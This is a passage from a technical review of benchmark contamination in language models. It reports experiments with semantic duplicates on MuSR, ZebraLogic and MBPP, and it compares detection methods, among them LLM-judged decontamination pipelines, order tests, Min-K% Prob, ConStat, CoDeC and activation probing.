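| ZebraLogic | exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
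| ZebraLogic | reworded, clues shuffled, categories replaced | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | reworded, with new solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, scores on both halves rose by about 20 points, while scores on the control, TrueDetective, stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They acknowledge that the flat control is weak evidence. Olmo 3 scores close to random guessing on TrueDetective, which may be too hard for it to show any improvement.

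The equal gains on the two halves also complicate the argument about duplicates. The training data contained no duplicates of any kind for items in the unseen half, only other mysteries of the same type, and these helped just as much. The model seems to have learned how to solve MuSR mysteries rather than the answers to particular ones. It learned this partly from Opus 4.5, since solutions written by a weaker model produced smaller gains. Training on the most similar non-duplicates in Olmo 3's data barely changed the score, but those texts included nothing like a MuSR problem.

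The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by almost 9 points. This result is hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half the test set. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves by 7 to 9 points, but they raised the HumanEval score by 12. They seem to have improved programming ability in general, rather than producing shallow generalization.

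Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic number of duplicates. For MBPP, 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples for each test item. The researchers applied this rate to MuSR by adding four duplicates of each of 125 items to 10,000 ordinary training examples. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen items than models trained on clean data. Olmo 3 showed no difference after five passes, and part of its final gap arose because the clean model got worse.

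The rate occurs naturally only for MBPP, whose simple tasks are common in programming. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The estimate looks high even for MBPP, because at 4 in 10,000 for each of 257 test items, duplicates would make up about a tenth of the training data, unless many texts duplicate several items at once.

In the same experiment, exact copies raised Qwen3's score on the seen half to 99.2%, compared with 73.6% for semantic duplicates. Exact copies, which n-gram checks can find, are therefore still the more serious problem for the items they duplicate.

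### Where learning ends and contamination begins

Spiesberger and colleagues found many pairs that most people would not consider copies. In 63% of the Codeforces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems have different statements and share only an algorithm. One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a string. The matching problem in the training data is to find the largest sum of any run of numbers in a list. The same well-known method solves both, and a student who learned it from one problem and applied it to the other would deserve credit.

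The finding about n-gram checks doesn't depend on these cases. About 27% of the Codeforces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs do restate the test problem, either closely, in other words, or in another human or programming language. Even if every pair caught by any of the methods were one of these, all the methods together would still have missed about 60% of the restated Codeforces problems and 98% of the restated MBPP problems.

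Yao and colleagues propose defining contamination as knowledge of the test data that doesn't generalise, whatever form the training text took. This definition handles translated answers well, but it leaves open how far knowledge has to generalise. The MuSR training helped with new MuSR mysteries, so the higher score fairly estimates how the model would do on more of them, but it would be misleading as a measure of general reasoning. Yang and colleagues met a similar difficulty in GSM8K, where some training and test problems differ only in their names and numbers. They thought a model might memorise the solution pattern without being able to generalise beyond it, and left the question open.

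Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a broader objection, that developers may reasonably want to include every common kind of task in the training data. They accept this but think developers should then say so, because people normally take a test score to show how a model handles problems it hasn't trained on. For someone who needs simple Python functions, a model that has practised thousands of them is a good choice, and its MBPP score is a reasonable guide, though a much weaker one to how the model would handle an unfamiliar programming problem.

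## Other ways to detect contamination

Developers who have the training data can search it by meaning, which also finds the reworded and translated items that an n-gram check misses. Outsiders usually have only the trained model, so they have to look for signs of contamination in its scores, the probabilities it assigns to text, or its internal activations.

### Searching the training data by meaning

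The simplest search computes an embedding for every benchmark item and training text and flags pairs whose cosine similarity is above a threshold. However, no single threshold works. Yang and colleagues found that abstract algebra questions in MMLU resemble each other so closely that a threshold of 0.4 would flag many unrelated pairs. A threshold of 0.8 would solve this but would miss reworded sociology questions. A code-embedding model with a threshold of 0.8 caught only 0.20% of the MBPP duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues confirmed.

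Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to make a shortlist. Their LLM decontaminator finds the k training texts most similar to each benchmark item, then asks a strong language model, such as GPT-4, whether any of them is a reworded version of the item. They tested it on pairs of MMLU questions from three subjects, half matching and half random. Its F1 score, which is 1 if a method makes no errors, was between 0.94 and 0.99 for English rewordings and Chinese translations. One embedding model scored 0.985 on reworded algebra questions but 0.179 on translated ones. A multilingual embedding model handled the Chinese translations but scored 0.111 on reworded questions about US history.

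Random pairs are easier to reject than the close neighbours on a real shortlist, so these scores probably flatter the judge.

### Nemotron 3.5's pipeline

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a more elaborate version of the same idea. Nvidia's developers compared their post-training data, the examples used to refine a model after pretraining, with 30 benchmarks:

1. They reduced each training sample to its problem statement and removed standard text that recurs across a dataset.
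2. They calculated two signals for each sample and benchmark question. Verbatim overlap is the share of the question's n-grams, of 8 and 13 words, that occur in the sample. For semantic overlap, they cut both texts into overlapping pieces of 512 bytes and took the highest cosine similarity between any two pieces.
3. For each question, they shortlisted the 20 samples with the highest combined score and the top two on each signal. A pair went to the judge only if its semantic overlap was at least 0.75 or its verbatim overlap at least 0.5.
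4. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, gave each pair a label and a severity from 0 to 4. The developers removed samples with a contaminating label and a severity of 3 or more.

Four labels count as contamination: direct copy, paraphrase, answer leakage (solving the training problem gives the benchmark's answer) and method leakage (the same method solves both problems, and only surface details or numbers differ). The other two labels are style overlap (the problems share only a topic or format) and no contamination.

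To test the pipeline, Nvidia's developers altered the questions of two benchmarks in 13 ways, most of them at four strengths. Terminal-Bench 2.1 contains tasks for a computer terminal, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. They mixed the results with 12,763 questions from other benchmarks in similar fields. The judge found 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench tasks and 79.1% of the GPQA questions, and wrongly flagged only one of the others. Semantic overlap alone found 61.2% and 47.4%, and verbatim overlap about a quarter. With all the signals combined, the results for some of the alterations were:

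| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (verbatim copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Only the middle kept | 82.6% | 63.1% |
| Problem made more general | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words left out | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Most of the misses were among the strongest alterations, some of which no longer identify the original question, so the test is too strict in that respect. It may be too lenient in another, because it apparently measured the judge without the shortlist's limit of 24 samples per question. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions and the test used 9,702 altered versions, or 49 per question, so the judge could not have found 79.1% of them under that limit. The developers acknowledge that the pipeline always keeps a contaminated sample that doesn't reach the shortlist.

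On the real data, the pipeline removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the total. They matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0%, in 22 of the 30 benchmarks. MMLU-Pro accounted for 1,254 of these questions. A quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a selection from MATH, had a match. Some of the matching samples were in Chinese and asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator.

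### What a search by meaning costs

The most obvious drawback is the amount of computing required. The developer has to run an embedding model over every training text, and then a large language model over every shortlisted pair. In several of their searches, Yang and colleagues shortlisted one candidate per test question (k = 1), which for MMLU means 14,042 calls to the large language model. With 100 candidates per question, as in the search of Olmo 3's data, MMLU would require 1.4 million calls. The number of training texts is also large. Nvidia's figures imply about 23 million post-training samples, and pretraining data is usually far larger.

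The judge also makes errors, although it is much better than a similarity threshold alone. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a model for computer security, compares four methods on the same training datasets. In one dataset, embeddings flagged 20.76% of Big Bench Hard, but only 0.4% remained after a language model checked the matches. In another, exact matching flagged 83.1% of CTI-VSP, a security benchmark, while embeddings with a language model's check flagged 72.6%. A search by meaning can apparently miss even exact copies, so it is worth keeping an n-gram check alongside it, as Nvidia did.

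Finally, the results depend on what counts as a duplicate. Under Nvidia's rules, a GSM8K training problem that differs from a test problem only in its names and numbers would count as method leakage, and would be removed if the judge rated the advantage as serious enough. A judge that looks only for rewordings would keep it. Two searches of the same data can therefore find very different amounts of contamination, even if neither judge makes a mistake.

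### Testing for the benchmark's published order

A benchmark's file lists its items in a fixed order, which is usually arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to assign that order a higher probability than any other, but a model trained on the file may have memorised which item follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

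1. Join the items in their published order and add up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens.
2. Shuffle the items m times and do the same for each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffled versions that score higher than the published order. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1) / (m + 1).

If the model hasn't seen the file, the published order is equally likely to rank anywhere among the shuffled ones. With 99 shuffles, it would rank first by chance once in 100 times, so ranking first gives p = 0.01. A lower p-value needs more shuffles, and each one requires another run of the model on the whole benchmark. So Oren and colleagues also split the file into groups of consecutive items and shuffled the items within each group. They then used a t-test across the groups to check whether the published order scored higher than the shuffled orders did on average.

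The test is valid only if the order of the items is arbitrary. If the items are numbered, for example, a model can assign a higher probability to the published order without having seen it. As a control, Oren and colleagues used BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical literature. They left out 14 of MMLU's 57 parts because the test flagged them for BioMedLM or for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU.

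They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets. The grouped test gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for every set that appeared 10 or more times, but it detected none of the three that appeared once. It became reliable when a set appeared about four times. They found little evidence of contamination in five existing models. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy (school science questions), which is borderline because they ran more than 30 tests.

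The test depends on the model having memorised which item follows which. If the training data had the items on separate web pages or in a different order, it didn't contain that sequence, however well the model knows each item. The test can also miss paraphrases, because the model hasn't memorised the wording that the test uses. A high p-value therefore doesn't show that the model is uncontaminated, though a low one is strong evidence that it trained on the file.

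### Testing single texts with Min-K% Prob

Membership tests try to establish whether one particular text was in the training data. A well-known one is Min-K% Prob, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023. Even a fluent text usually contains a few words that a model finds improbable, and training on the text should make them less so. The score is the average log-probability of the least likely k% of tokens:

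score = (1 / |E|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens xᵢ in E,

where E is the set of those tokens. For example, take a text of ten tokens with k = 20. If the two least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, the score is −3.9. If training raises these to 0.2 and 0.3, it is −1.4. A score above a chosen threshold suggests that the model has seen the text.

This works much less well on pretraining data than early results suggested. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes two of the studies that showed this. Duan and colleagues tested this kind of method on Pythia models, using texts from the training and test portions of the Pile, and it did barely better than chance. They attributed this to the size of the Pile, which the models went through about once in training, and to near-duplicates that make the distinction between seen and unseen texts less clear.

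Das and colleagues explained why other evaluations had looked better. In several of them, the seen texts were older than the unseen ones, so the two groups differed in topic and style, and a classifier could tell them apart without using the language model. Braun confirmed this on one such set, WikiMIA, where a classifier that used only the text was about 86% accurate. Those evaluations had therefore measured the difference between old and new texts as well as any memorisation.

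### Comparing scores with ConStat

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination by its effect, as a score that is higher than the model's results on comparable questions would predict. Their method needs only scores, so it also works for models whose token probabilities are secret:

1. Choose a reference set similar to the benchmark, and test about 20 other models on both.
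2. Match the lowest score on the reference set with the lowest on the benchmark, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. Fit a smooth curve through these points, which corrects for any difference in difficulty.
3. Use the curve to predict the suspected model's benchmark score from its score on the reference set, and subtract the prediction from the actual score.

In their illustration, the curve predicts that a model scoring 60% on the reference set will score 37% on the benchmark. The model actually scores 72%, so the estimated effect is 35 percentage points. They calculate a p-value by repeatedly resampling both the items and the reference models.

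The choice of reference set determines what the method can find. Reworded items expose a model that knows only the original wording. New items of the same kind also expose a model that has learned the specific problems. A different benchmark for the same skill exposes a gain limited to one benchmark. Olmo 3's gain on the MuSR mysteries was limited in this way, and new mysteries would not have exposed it.

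Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned 61 usable models on benchmark items or rewordings of them. Using new items as the reference, ConStat detected contamination in 98.4% of the models. The best earlier method detected it in 70.5%, even with a threshold tuned on items known to be clean. Among existing models, ConStat estimated that contamination added 8.3 points to Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K and 6.6 points to Llama 3 70B's score on ARC-Challenge.

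The order test had found no evidence of contamination for Mistral 7B on GSM8K (p = 0.51). Both results can be right, because the model may have trained on scattered or reworded GSM8K problems, or on many similar ones. That would raise its score without teaching it the order of the problems in the file.

A gap between two different benchmarks is harder to interpret. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than its result on MathQA predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the difference in format caused the gap, because the model could reason in writing before answering GSM8K questions but had to choose an answer immediately on MathQA. The method also measures contamination only relative to the reference models, so it will find little if they are all contaminated to a similar degree.

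### Measuring the effect of extra examples with CoDeC

A model usually predicts a text better after reading a similar one. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) found that the extra example often makes predictions worse for datasets in the training data. It adds little that the model hasn't already learned, and it can disrupt the recall of memorised text. Their method, CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), measures the average log-probability of each item's tokens with and without another item from the same dataset before it. The score is the percentage of items for which the extra example lowers this average.

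In tests on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% Prob. AUC is the probability that a seen dataset scores higher than an unseen one, so 50% is chance. But the unseen datasets all dated from after the models' training, so the criticism by Das and colleagues may apply here too.

The fine-tuning experiments avoid this problem because they compare the same dataset before and after training. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on datasets, including some the models had not seen before, and the CoDeC scores rose above 90% each time. This is good evidence that CoDeC responds to training, although fine-tuning on one dataset exposes a model to it much more heavily than a few copies in a large collection would.

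CoDeC can't identify which items a model has seen. After fine-tuning on part of MMLU, a model also had a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had not seen. Training on cropped or otherwise altered items also raised the score on the originals, so CoDeC can catch some contamination that an n-gram check misses.

Zawalski and colleagues treat a CoDeC score above 80% as a warning, along with any score far above those of other models on the same dataset. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but highly varied ones can reach 60%. They applied CoDeC to more than 40 recent models and found most well below the warning level on common benchmarks, with a few outliers. The largest models generally had very low scores. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models generalise better, but the scores could also be low because an extra example disturbs a large model's memory less.

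### Probing internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. If memorised items produce distinctive activations, a probe might separate them from unseen ones. Liu and colleagues reported some success with this on WikiMIA, but a probe can also pick up the differences in topic and style that make WikiMIA unreliable.

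Braun tried to remove these confounders in August 2026. He measured how the probe's accuracy changed from layer to layer, then subtracted a baseline measured on two groups of unseen texts that differed in style by a similar amount. On well-matched texts from the Pile, he found no sign of contamination in two Pythia models. On WikiMIA, he could not reach a conclusion under his rules because the text alone was enough to tell the groups apart.

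The better experiment used models that Oren and colleagues had trained on a random selection of PIQA items, with 7 or 50 copies of each. The remaining PIQA items served as the unseen group, so the two groups differed only by chance. One of four tests gave p = 0.0075, but it was for items copied 7 times. If the probe was detecting memorisation, items copied 50 times should have given the stronger result. The baseline also depended on how Braun split the unseen texts. Once he allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and no test showed contamination.

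The order test, by contrast, gave a p-value too small to compute for PIQA at 50 copies. The model had clearly memorised something about the file, but the probe could not detect it in the activations for individual items. Braun doesn't rule out other kinds of trace, since his probe detects only linear patterns and he tested it on only one benchmark.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it needs | What it can find | Verdict concerns |
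|---|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning with a judge (LLM decontaminator, Nemotron 3.5) | Training data, an embedding model and a strong language model | Copies, paraphrases, translations and related problems that reach the shortlist | Single items |
| Order test | Token probabilities and a benchmark in arbitrary order | Verbatim copies of the file in its published order, from about four copies | Whole benchmark |
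| Min-K% Prob | Token probabilities and a threshold | Strongly memorised texts; close to chance on typical pretraining data | Single items |
| ConStat | Scores of the model and about 20 others on the benchmark and a reference set | Scores that don't carry over to comparable questions, whatever the cause | Whole benchmark |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities and about 100 items | Training on the benchmark or closely related data | Whole benchmark |
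| Activation probing | The model's activations and a well-matched set of unseen items | Nothing reliable so far once confounders are controlled | A set of items |
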